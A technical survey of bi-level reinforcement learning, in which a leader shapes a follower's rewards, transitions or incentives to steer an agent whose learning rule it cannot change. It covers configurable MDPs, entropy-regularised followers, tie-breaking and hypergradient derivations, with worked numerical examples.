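# Steering a Learning Agent Through Its Environment When Its Learning Rule Cannot Be Changed

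## Influencing a learner that cannot be retrained

Environment design means changing an agent's surroundings so that the agent, while pursuing its own objective, comes to behave as someone else wants. The agent may be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In the reinforcement learning version of this problem, the agent is still learning and the designer cannot change its learning algorithm. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse whose robots arrive with a built-in adaptation algorithm. The designer can set features of the warehouse but leaves the algorithm alone, and so can influence the robots only through how they adapt to the building.

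Researchers have called the designer an interested party, a teacher, a principal and a configurator. In recent work, they usually call the designer the *leader* and the learning agent the *follower*.

### The follower's task

The standard model of the follower's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the follower is in some *state* $s$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and its load) and takes an *action* $b$. It receives a *reward* $r_F(s,b)$, which is a number, and moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s,b)$. A distribution $\rho_0$ fixes where it starts. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on the route by which the follower got there. The follower's *policy* $g(b \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes each action in each state, and learning consists of changing this policy so as to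 increase

$$J_F(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_F^{\,t}\, r_F(s_t,b_t)\right].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma_F$, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma_F = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the follower's expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under its policy. The *action-value function* $Q(s,b)$ is the same expectation when the follower first takes action $b$ and then returns to its policy, so $Q(s,b) = r_F(s,b) + \gamma_F\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest $Q$.

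A designer can use these numbers to steer a robot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with a load that earns it a reward of 10 on delivery, and $\gamma_F = 0.9$. One route takes three moves and crosses an area where people pick goods by hand. The other takes five moves and avoids them. The reward comes with the last move, so at the junction the short route is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the long one $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.6$. A robot that has learned its task takes the short route, but the designer would rather it kept away from the people. A penalty of 2 for entering the area lowers the short route's value to 6.1, and the robot learns to go round, using the same algorithm as before. A penalty of 1 is too small, because the short route is still worth 7.1. A speed limit that stretches the short route to six moves also works, since $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx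 5.9$. The designer could also park idle robots on the far side of the building, where they seldom reach the junction.

### What the leader can change

The penalty, the speed limit and the parking place act on the rewards, the transitions and the starting states. A *configurable MDP* is an MDP in which some of these depend on a list of numbers $\theta$, the *configuration*, that the leader sets. In the version that Kudo and colleagues use, all three may depend on it:

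$$\mathcal{M}_\theta = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, p^\theta, \rho_0^\theta, r_F^\theta, \gamma_F).$$

Changing $\theta$ does not change the set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the set of actions $\mathcal{B}$, the follower's discount factor or the learning algorithm.

One leader may use several of these levers at once. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) describes a government that sets an income tax and a value-added tax while households decide how much to work and consume. The value-added tax affects the households' reward by changing what they get out of consumption, while the income tax affects the transitions by changing how fast wealth builds up from one period to the next.

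The leader has a reward of its own, $r_L$, and it earns that reward from what the follower does. Write $J_F(\theta,g)$ for the follower's objective under configuration $\theta$. The follower's *best response* $g^*_\theta$ is the policy that maximises it. The leader then faces the *bi-level problem*

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_L(\theta, g^*_\theta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad g^*_\theta = \arg\max_{g}\, J_F(\theta, g),$$

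in which the leader's objective has two terms, $J_L(\theta,g) = R_L(\theta,g) + \Phi_L(\theta)$. The first, $R_L$, is the leader's expected discounted reward: the same kind of sum as the follower's, but with the leader's own discount factor $\gamma_L$ and with the reward $r_L$, which may itself depend on $\theta$.

The last term, $\Phi_L$, depends only on the configuration and can represent the cost of the changes. Some costs also depend on behaviour. In the contracts that Thoma and colleagues treat as one application, the leader adds to the follower's reward out of its own, and pays only when the process makes the transition named in the contract.

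The problem is hard because $\theta$ appears in $J_L$ twice. A configuration affects the leader directly, through the leader's own reward and the movement of the process, and indirectly, through the policy that the follower learns in response. The leader chooses only $\theta$ and must accept the $g$ that results.

Problems of this kind are older than reinforcement learning. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) traces them to Stackelberg's work on two decision-makers, one of whom moves first. It defines them without mentioning learning, as problems in which a leader picks $x$ and a follower solves an optimisation problem whose terms depend on $x$. The bilevel literature also covers ties, in which two policies serve the follower equally well but the leader unequally. The leader's payoff then depends on which policy the follower chooses, so optimistic and pessimistic analyses give different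 answers. Kudo and colleagues avoid ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the follower's objective (entropy regularisation), which leaves exactly one best response to each configuration.

A leader may also be unable to change the environment and only able to act in it. In a two-player *Markov game*, the leader takes actions $a$ in the same environment as the follower, according to a policy $f_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ now denotes the policy's parameters. Rewards and transitions depend on both players' actions, $r_F(s,a,b)$ and $p(s' \mid s,a,b)$. In the version of Kudo and colleagues, the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. For the follower, the leader's policy is part of the environment, and the probability of meeting state $s'$ together with leader action $a'$ is $p(s' \mid s,a,b)\,f_\theta(a' \mid s')$, so the bi-level problem keeps its form.

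An agent that steers a learner by acting in its environment needs a policy the learner can observe, a requirement that a wall or a speed limit meets automatically. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a small game in which the leader commits to playing its first action with probability $p$. When $p$ is below one half, the follower prefers its second action and the leader earns $3 + p$. When $p$ is above one half, the follower switches and the leader earns only $1 + p$. A leader that must play one action for certain can therefore earn at most 3, whereas one that commits to a probability just under one half earns almost 3.5. The leader gets this extra payoff only if the follower observes the commitment.

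### Three degrees of access

The bi-level problem does not specify how the leader finds out what $g^*_\theta$ is. Published methods differ widely on this, and a result obtained with close access to the follower may not hold for a leader with less access.

At one extreme, the leader directs the follower's training. Thoma and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that works only if the follower solves its MDP by one prescribed procedure and the leader can access the computation as it runs. They also offer a faster variant of their own method for followers that let the leader control their training, including when each round of learning stops. Such control is a reasonable assumption for a company that trains both parties, but not for the warehouse.

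In the *decentralised setting*, the leader cannot intervene in the follower's training and sees only the result. Kudo and colleagues assume a *white-box follower*, meaning that the leader can read its policy and value functions once the follower has finished learning. They point out that "decentralised" does not imply "black-box", because many industrial controllers compute their behaviour from a known formula. In one of their test cases, a building's heating and cooling units follow a linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that finds the best control action by solving a matrix equation. Anyone who has the equations of the building and the regulator's cost function can work out what the regulator will do, but may still have good reason not to change it.

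The extreme case is the *black-box follower*, where the leader sees only the states the follower passes through and the actions it takes. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at human followers, such as drivers who share the road with automated cars. No one can observe a driver's reward function, and writing a plausible one by hand is notoriously difficult. The leader does know how $\theta$ changes the transitions, because it built the environment.

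Methods are easy to misclassify as white-box or black-box. Thoma and colleagues say that their method relies only on trajectories (records of the follower's behaviour) and that the leader need not know the learning algorithm. Kusaka and colleagues nonetheless list it among the methods that need the follower's true reward. Both descriptions are fair. A change in the transitions affects the follower according to how much it values the states it now reaches, and a record of states and actions does not contain those values. Kudo and colleagues suggest that a leader without direct access can often estimate the policy and the values from samples. This is plausible for the policy, because the leader can count how often the follower takes each action. It is much less plausible for the values because, as Kusaka and colleagues stress, different rewards can produce identical behaviour.

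All these methods also depend on the follower reaching its best response, or coming close. Kudo and colleagues assume that it always does, and leave followers that learn badly to future work.

### Where the problem came from

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the first formal treatment within MDPs, considers an interested party, the leader, that can add a reward $\Delta(s)$ to each state but cannot force any action on the agent. The additions cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total must stay within a budget. The agent then plans for the sum of its old reward and the new one. Even when the leader knows the agent's reward, finding the best incentives is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Zhang and Parkes proved this by turning the knapsack problem into one of incentives. Carrying an item lowers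 the agent's reward, the leader must make up that loss to have the item carried, and the budget is the capacity of the knapsack. The task is easier if the leader already knows which policy it wants. A linear program, which computers solve routinely, then finds the incentives with the smallest total or shows that none will work. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) develops that case both for an agent whose reward the leader knows and for one whose reward it has to infer.

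Zhang and Parkes (2008) listed the approach's assumptions in a companion workshop paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*. The agent must be able to compute an optimal policy, and the interested party must observe that policy in full. The agent's reward must not change over time. The agent must also be myopic, meaning that it responds to current incentives and does not misbehave now to extract better ones later. They conceded that the conditions on the agent are hard to satisfy, but expected mild violations to do little harm. The interested party's access falls between white-box and black-box, since it sees the whole policy but may know nothing about the reward behind it.

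The workshop paper also gives a small example of the limits of incentives. In an environment with two states, two actions (stay and move), and rewards attached to states, no choice of rewards makes an agent strictly prefer to stay whichever state it is in, because each state would have to be worth more than the other. Attaching rewards to state-action pairs instead removes this limit.

In 2009, Zhang, Chen and Parkes generalized the idea in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. They described an agent with "a fixed way of making decisions" and a designer who can change anything that enters into those decisions, such as the layout of a website or the obstacles and lighting around a robot. The designer knows the agent's decision rule but may not know its preferences, and learns about them by changing the environment and watching how the agent responds. Economists had studied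 similar questions in principal-agent theory, where a firm writes contracts for employees. Zhang and colleagues noted that their designer, by contrast, sees the agent's actions, interacts with the agent repeatedly, and can change things other than pay.

Their worked cases still changed only rewards or costs. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, left the reward alone and changed the transitions. They give the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Sweets increase the child's effort but don't make riding easier to learn, so the parent fits safety wheels and gradually raises them. The teacher in this model makes its changes between iterations of the learner's algorithm, and plans them using a model of how that algorithm updates. It doesn't change the learning rule, but it needs a detailed knowledge of the rule that the warehouse designer may not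 have.

Eight years later, Metelli, Mutti and Restelli introduced the name "configurable MDP" in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018). They allowed any part of the MDP to vary in principle, but worked only with the transitions. Their problem was cooperative, in that a single algorithm searches for the configuration and policy that together maximise one reward. For example, a driver adjusts both the car and their driving, and a teaching system adapts its questions to the student. The framework supplies a model of the environment for the leader's problem, but it has no conflict of interests, and its algorithm updates the policy directly, which the leader cannot do.

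Metelli and colleagues had used the example of a supermarket supervisor who arranges the shelves to satisfy the customer. In 2021, *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, gave the configurator and the agent separate rewards. In its version of the example, the owner arranges the shelves for profit, while the customer wants to buy the essentials and leave. The configurator does not know the agent's reward. It tries configurations from a finite list and observes what the agent does, and in one version it also sees a noisy reading of the agent's reward. The agent answers every configuration with a best response, and if several are equally good, it chooses the one that is best for the configurator.

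Thoma and colleagues replaced the finite list of configurations with a continuous range, and several followers with different preferences may respond to the one chosen. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise has one leader, which makes side payments to many independent followers and tries to keep the cost low. With continuous settings, a leader no longer needs to try every option. It can calculate how a small change to one setting would affect its payoff, then move the setting in the better direction. This only helps if the follower's behaviour also changes gradually. It would not help with the robot at the junction, whose route stays the same until the penalty reaches about 1.5 and then switches abruptly.

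## Why the theory needs a learner that chooses partly at random

A follower that always takes the best available action gives the leader very little information. At the junction, a leader that raises the robot's penalty from 0.5 to 0.6 sees no change in behaviour, and cannot tell whether the robot would switch after a small further increase or only after a large one. Most of the theory therefore assumes a follower whose choices are partly random.

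### Ties and jumps

At the switching point, either route is a best response, and so is any random mixture of the two. The leader's objective then "is not a function" (*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*) until the analysis adds a convention for breaking ties. Under the optimistic convention, the follower picks the best response that most favors the leader, and under the pessimistic one, it picks the one that least favors the leader. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) treats the pessimistic version as harder, because the leader must then solve a max-min problem in which the minimum is taken only over the follower's best responses.

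Either convention defines the leader's payoff at a tie, but the payoff still jumps there. *Neural Operators Can Play Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives a small example. The leader picks a number $u_0$ between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks $u_1$ from the same range. The follower wants to minimize $u_0u_1$, while the leader wants $u_1$ to be high. If $u_0$ is positive, the follower picks 0. If $u_0$ is 0, the follower is indifferent, and an optimistic leader assumes it will pick 1. The leader's payoff therefore drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $u_0$ rises above 0, even though both players' objectives are smooth.

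A leader that optimises tends to choose configurations where the follower's options are exactly tied, although such ties are usually coincidences in a configuration picked at random. In the commitment game from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the leader's best probability $p$ of playing its first action is one half, which makes the follower exactly indifferent between its first and second actions. The leader earns 3.5 there if the follower still takes its second action, but only 1.5 if the follower takes its first, which is less than the 2 it would get without committing to anything. The monograph says that solvers for such problems are "numerically delicate" because the optimum lies at this point. The same thing happens wherever the leader has to give something up to influence the follower, because the smallest effective incentive is the one that only just changes the follower's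 choice.

One approach is to accept the jumps and search the regions between them. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) divides the leader's strategies into regions within which no follower changes its action, and shows that the number of regions does not grow exponentially with the number of followers. This works for games with a single round of choices, but in an MDP the follower chooses an action for every state. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion deterministic policies, any of which might have its own region.

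### A bonus for randomness

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, gave both defects, the undefined response and the jumps, as reasons for changing the model of the follower. Their remedy, which most later work shares, is entropy regularisation. The *entropy* of a policy in state $s$,

$$H(g;s) = -\sum_b g(b\mid s)\log g(b\mid s),$$

measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is zero when the follower always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The follower now maximises

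$$J_F(\theta,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_F^{\,t}\Big(r_F^\theta(s_t,b_t) + \beta H(g;s_t)\Big)\right],$$

where the *entropy weight* $\beta > 0$ sets how much reward the follower would give up for the sake of randomness.

To see what such a follower does, hold the action values fixed and consider one state. The follower chooses probabilities that maximise its average $Q$ plus $\beta$ times the entropy. The first part is linear in the probabilities and the entropy is strictly concave, so the sum has a single peak. The peak is the *Boltzmann policy*,

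$$g(b\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,b)-V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_{b}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ include the entropy bonuses that the follower expects to collect later, and $V$ also includes the bonus for the present state. Every action has a nonzero probability. The odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values, and each increase of $\beta$ in that gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Two actions of equal value get equal probability, so ties need no separate rule.

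Suppose the robot has $\beta = 0.5$ and has a choice only at the junction. With no penalty, it takes the long route 4% of the time. A penalty of 1, which had no effect on the strict robot, raises this to 25%, and a penalty of 2 raises it to 72%. The leader can now see the effect of a small change in the penalty even when the two routes are not equally good.

With many steps, the policy depends on $Q$, which depends on the value of later states, which depends on the policy. To resolve this circularity, we can start with any guess at $V$ for all states, compute $Q$ from it, use the formula above to get a new $V$, and repeat. If two guesses are at most $d$ apart, the resulting values are at most $\gamma_F d$ apart, so with $\gamma_F = 0.9$, fifty rounds shrink any disagreement to about half a per cent of its original size. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample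 Complexity* (2026) uses this property to prove that exactly one $V$ stays the same under this calculation, and the formula then gives exactly one best response.

The best response is also differentiable, as Thoma and colleagues stress, provided that the rewards and transitions themselves vary smoothly with $\theta$. Chen and colleagues give the derivative, which in the present notation is

$$\nabla_\theta\, g(b\mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,g(b\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\big(Q(s,b)-V(s)\big).$$

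The follower shifts towards an action if the change in $\theta$ raises that action's value by more than it raises the value of the state. The factor $1/\beta$ means that a follower with little randomness can react very sharply. The factor $g(b\mid s)$ means that the follower hardly changes its probability of taking an action it almost never takes.

This changes the leader's best plan in the small commitment game. A follower with $\beta = 0.1$ shifts gradually towards its first action as $p$ approaches one half, rather than switching suddenly at that point. The leader does best at $p \approx 0.32$, where it earns about 3.27. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best $p$ rises to 0.47 and the leader earns 3.47. In both cases the leader stays below the point of indifference, where a Boltzmann follower splits evenly between its actions and the leader earns 2.5.

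### An illustration with two actions

A made-up example shows how much depends on the size of $\beta$. A follower makes one choice. Action A earns it 1 and action B earns it $0.8 + x$, where $x \ge 0$ is a subsidy that the leader sets. The leader wants B, and has to fund the subsidy whatever the follower does, so its payoff is the probability of B minus $x$. A strict follower would switch to B at $x = 0.2$, and the leader could earn almost 0.8 by going just past that point. A Boltzmann follower takes B with probability

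$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((0.2-x)/\beta\big)},$$

and the leader's payoff $P - x$ changes with $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}(P-x) = -1 + \frac{P(1-P)}{\beta}.$$

The $-1$ is the *direct term*, the effect of a higher subsidy on the leader if the follower's policy stays the same. The fraction is the *influence term*, the effect of the follower changing its policy. Their sum is the *hypergradient*, whose general form for MDPs requires more mathematics. A leader that uses only the direct term follows the *naive gradient*. In this example the naive gradient is $-1$ everywhere, so this leader never pays anything.

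With $\beta = 0.1$ and no subsidy, the follower takes B with probability 0.119. The influence term is 1.05, so the hypergradient is $+0.05$, which is small but has the right sign. A leader that follows the hypergradient in small steps reaches $x \approx 0.41$, where the follower takes B 89% of the time and the leader earns 0.48.

With $\beta = 0.05$ the follower is closer to the strict one, and the leader could do better still, earning 0.60 at $x \approx 0.34$. But a leader that starts at $x = 0$ stays there and earns 0.018. The probability of B is only 0.018 at that point, and a small subsidy barely raises it, so the influence term is 0.35 and the hypergradient is $-0.65$. The hypergradient turns positive only after $x$ passes about 0.056, and the payoff returns to its starting level only when $x$ is about 0.1.

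| Entropy weight β | Payoff at x = 0 | Hypergradient at x = 0 | Best x | Payoff at best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | +0.05 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | −0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The hypergradient in the second row is exact, because there is no sampling noise and the leader knows the follower perfectly. With weak regularisation the leader still gets stuck, because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current configuration, and the follower responds to subsidies outside it. Better gradient estimates would not help, but starting from several subsidies would, since any start above 0.056 leads to the good solution.

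High randomness also limits the leader, for a different reason. The influence term is at most $1/(4\beta)$, so when $\beta$ is above 0.25, an extra unit of subsidy always costs more than it brings in, and the leader does best to pay nothing.

### As the randomness shrinks

Many researchers who use entropy regularisation want an answer for the ordinary follower, which has no bonus. For a fixed configuration, *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proves that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the Boltzmann policy approaches the optimal policy with the highest entropy. The proof assumes that the follower may start in any state and that its movements are well mixed under every policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds a single limit in the finite case. The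 limit therefore has its own rule for breaking ties, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. In the two-action example, the follower splits evenly at $x = 0.2$ and the leader earns 0.3. By paying slightly more, the leader can get as close as it likes to 0.8, but no subsidy earns it exactly 0.8.

The older estimate of the follower's loss from regularisation is proportional to $\beta$. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, replaced it with a much smaller one, of the order

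$$\exp(-\Delta/\beta),$$

up to slower-growing factors, where $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best one. They also proved a matching lower bound. At $x = 0$ in the example, $\Delta$ is 0.2. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the follower's loss from 0.024 to 0.0036, a fall by a factor of more than six.

This result is weak for a leader because $\Delta$ depends on the configuration and shrinks to zero as the configuration approaches a tie. As $\beta$ falls, the leader's best subsidy moves towards the tie at 0.2. At the best subsidy for each $\beta$, the follower still takes A with a probability of roughly $\beta$ (11% at $\beta = 0.1$, 5% at 0.05 and 2% at 0.02), so the exponential improvement disappears at the subsidy the leader would choose.

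Zeng and colleagues give bounds that look more useful to a leader, but they are informative only for problems in which the best response does not jump, which are the problems that need regularisation least. The regularised and unregularised best responses differ by at most a constant times $\beta$, and so do the corresponding hypergradients. The constant is the same for all configurations. The bounds assume that the matrix of second derivatives of the follower's objective (the Hessian) stays invertible all the way down to $\beta = 0$. This fails at a tie, where an unregularised follower's objective is flat. In the two-action example, the bound on the best response fails. If the subsidy exceeds 0.2 by exactly $\beta$, the Boltzmann follower takes B with probability 0.73, while the strict follower takes it with probability 1. The gap of 0.27 is the same however small $\beta$ becomes.

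Thoma and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the regularised problem approaches the unregularised one for both the leader and the follower. The table is consistent with this: the best payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.70, toward 0.8. Over the same range, the hypergradient at $x = 0$ falls to $-1$, the value of the naive gradient. A smaller $\beta$ brings the leader's problem closer to the original but also makes it harder to solve by small steps.

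Chen and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both deal with this by starting with a large $\beta$ and lowering it during training. This works well in the example. The leader climbs to 0.41 while $\beta$ is 0.1, and when $\beta$ drops to 0.05, the hypergradient moves it back down to 0.34, on the right side of the valley. Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-by-ten grid, where the leader places a goal and the follower tries to reach it. The leader wants the goal near the centre and the follower moving down and to the right. A shrinking $\beta$ gave a better final result than either of the two fixed values they tried.

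### Whose β it is

A leader can lower $\beta$ on a schedule only if it runs the follower's training. In the decentralised setting, $\beta$ is a property of the follower, like its discount factor, and the leader cannot change it. A leader that guesses $\beta$ wrongly can earn much less. In the two-action example, a leader that assumes the follower is a strict optimiser would set $x = 0.21$ and expect to earn 0.79. If the follower's $\beta$ is 0.1, the follower takes B barely more than half the time and the leader earns 0.32, when it could have earned 0.48.

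The assumption plausibly fits some followers. Chen and colleagues read it as bounded rationality, meaning that the agent makes mistakes, but makes those that lose a lot of reward less often than those that lose little. Kudo and colleagues note that researchers who infer an expert's rewards from observed behaviour often assume entropy regularisation, because it naturally accounts for experts whose behaviour varies. Neither argument shows that a given person or machine follows the Boltzmann formula.

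Many machines are trained to take the action they currently rate highest most of the time and a random one otherwise. With two actions and 10% random choices, the probability of taking an action jumps from 5% to 95% when its value overtakes the other's. This randomness does not depend on how close the two values are, so it does not smooth the leader's problem. By contrast, the textbook form of a linear quadratic regulator, the building controller in one of the test cases of Kudo and colleagues, picks a single action in each state and still responds smoothly to changes in its settings. Its cost function rises steeply enough around the best action that no other action can tie with it. *Neural Operators Can Play Dynamic Stackelberg Games* proves that this property, strong convexity of the follower's problem, is sufficient for a continuous response. Randomness that depends on how close the values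 are is therefore one way to get a smooth response, and the most convenient one for followers that choose from a short list of actions.

Language models trained on human feedback are an intermediate case. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* sets out, the training objective penalises the model for departing from a reference policy. The best response is then still unique, but it multiplies the Boltzmann weights by the reference probabilities:

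$$g(b\mid s) \propto g_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,b)/\beta\big).$$

If the reference policy never takes an action, no reward will make the follower take it. Actions that the reference policy rarely takes require larger subsidies. Suppose the reference policy in the two-action example takes B only 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the leader then needs a subsidy of 0.66 to make the follower choose B half the time, compared with 0.2 before, and the leader earns only about 0.02 even with its best subsidy.

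A leader that assumes the Boltzmann form can at least measure $\beta$. Raising $x$ by 0.1 multiplies the odds of B by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.05, so in this one-step case the leader can estimate $\beta$ by trying two subsidies and observing enough of the follower's choices. A third subsidy tests the form itself, because equal increases in $x$ multiply a Boltzmann follower's odds of choosing B by the same factor.

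## How a leader calculates the effect of its changes on the learner

In the two-action example, one line of calculus gave the influence term because the follower made a single choice. In an MDP, the follower chooses in every state, and each choice depends on the value of what comes later, so a change in $\theta$ may shift all of its choices. Several research groups have derived formulas for the combined effect. Their hypergradient formulas agree, but the methods built on them differ in what the leader must observe.

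### The general formula

Suppose a list of free numbers $y$ describes the follower's policy, for example the probabilities of all actions but one in each state. Write $y^*(\theta)$ for the list that describes the best response. The chain rule splits the leader's gradient into the direct term and the influence term:

$$\nabla_\theta J_L=\underbrace{\partial_\theta J_L(\theta,y^*)}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{dy^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\partial_y J_L(\theta,y^*)}_{\text{influence term}}.$$

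The symbol $\partial$ marks a derivative that holds everything else fixed. The difficult part is $dy^*/d\theta$, the change in the best response.

The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, supplies it. At the best response the follower cannot gain by changing $y$ slightly, so $\partial_y J_F(\theta,y^*)=0$. This has to stay true when $\theta$ changes and $y^*$ changes with it. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ therefore gives

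$$\partial^2_{y\theta}J_F+\partial^2_{yy}J_F\,\frac{dy^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dy^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\partial^2_{yy}J_F\right)^{-1}\partial^2_{y\theta}J_F.$$

The matrix to invert is the follower's Hessian. In the two-action example, $y$ is the probability $P$ of action B. The second derivative of the follower's objective is $-\beta/(P(1-P))$ and the mixed derivative is 1, so $dP/dx=P(1-P)/\beta$, which is the influence term found earlier.

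Thoma and colleagues avoid this route because computing and inverting the Hessian can take a lot of computation and be numerically unstable. A small grid world with 104 states and four actions has 312 free probabilities, so its Hessian has about 97,000 entries. A neural network policy with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries. The leader would have to estimate these second derivatives from noisy samples, and inverting the Hessian magnifies errors in directions where it is close to zero. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.01$ and $P=0.5$, the true second derivative is $-0.04$. An error of 0.01 in estimating it changes the calculated response from 25 to either 20 or 33.

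Researchers also doubted that the formula applied to reinforcement learning. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) pointed out that the usual proofs require the follower's problem to be strongly convex, which it is not when the objective is discounted reward as a function of the policy. They concluded that implicit gradients are not well defined here. But strong convexity is only a sufficient condition. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) proved that, with entropy regularisation, the hypergradient exists even without strong convexity. They differentiated the equation that determines the follower's values rather than differentiating the follower's objective.

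### How the Boltzmann policy removes the Hessian

For a Boltzmann follower, the leader can replace the implicit function theorem with the explicit derivative of the policy that Chen and colleagues gave. The subscript $F$ now marks the follower's values, because the leader will need values of its own. The difference $A_F(s,b)=Q_F(s,b)-V_F(s)$ is the follower's *advantage* for action $b$. Dividing the derivative by the policy itself gives

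$$\nabla_\theta\log g(b\mid s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta A_F(s,b).$$

This contains no Hessian, so the leader only has to find out how $Q_F$ and $V_F$ change with $\theta$.

These two changes are linked. Differentiating $V_F(s)=\beta\log\sum_b\exp(Q_F(s,b)/\beta)$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta V_F(s)=\sum_b g(b\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b).$$

The change in a state's value is the average change in its action values, weighted by the current policy. The follower's policy also changes, but at an optimum a small policy change has no first-order effect on the follower's own value.

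To find $\nabla_\theta Q_F$, start from $Q_F(s,b)=r_F(s,b)+\gamma_F\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,b)V_F(s')$. The configuration may affect the reward, the transition probabilities and the value of the next state. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the derivative is an average over the transitions that the follower actually makes:

$$\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)=\nabla_\theta r_F(s,b)+\gamma_F\,\mathbb{E}_{s',b'}\big[V_F(s')\nabla_\theta\log p(s'\mid s,b)+\nabla_\theta Q_F(s',b')\big].$$

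The same unknown appears on the right, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself pushes the unknown further into the future, and each round multiplies it by $\gamma_F$ until it vanishes. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_F^{\,t}\Big(\nabla_\theta r_F(s_t,b_t)+\gamma_F V_F(s_{t+1})\nabla_\theta\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,b_t)\Big)\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\,b_0=b\right].$$

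This looks like an ordinary action-value function, except that changes to rewards and transitions replace the rewards. A leader can estimate it by watching what the follower does after taking $b$ in $s$ and adding up the changes along the way.

Yang and colleagues reach the same result for changes in rewards. In their equation for $\nabla_\theta V_F$, the inverse of $I-\gamma_F P^g$ replaces the inverse of the Hessian, where $P^g$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the best response. $I-\gamma_F P^g$ always has an inverse because $\gamma_F$ is below 1, and the inverse equals $I+\gamma_F P^g+\gamma_F^2(P^g)^2+\dots$. Multiplying by this inverse adds up discounted changes along the follower's path, so sampling can replace matrix inversion.

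The leader still has to divide by $\beta$, which magnifies every error in the other quantities when the follower is nearly strict. But if the leader knows $\beta$, it no longer has to divide by a noisy estimate that might be close to zero.

### The hypergradient of a configurable MDP

Let $Q_L(s,b)$ be the leader's expected discounted reward after the follower takes action $b$ in state $s$ and then follows its best response. Let $V_L(s)$ be the average of $Q_L(s,b)$ over the follower's actions. Neither includes an entropy bonus, because the follower's randomness does not in itself benefit the leader.

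The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting probability $\rho_0(s_0)$, the follower's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. If a change in $\theta$ makes one of these events more likely, the leader gains in proportion to what it earns from that point on. Rewards that came before the event do not count, since the event cannot affect them. Adding up over all steps, and including the change in the leader's own reward, gives

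$$\nabla_\theta J_L=\nabla_\theta\Phi_L+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_L^{\,t}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta r_L(s_t,b_t)}_{\text{reward change}}+\underbrace{V_L(s_t)\nabla_\theta\log p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},b_{t-1})}_{\text{transition change}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,Q_L(s_t,b_t)\nabla_\theta A_F(s_t,b_t)}_{\text{influence}}\Big)\right].$$

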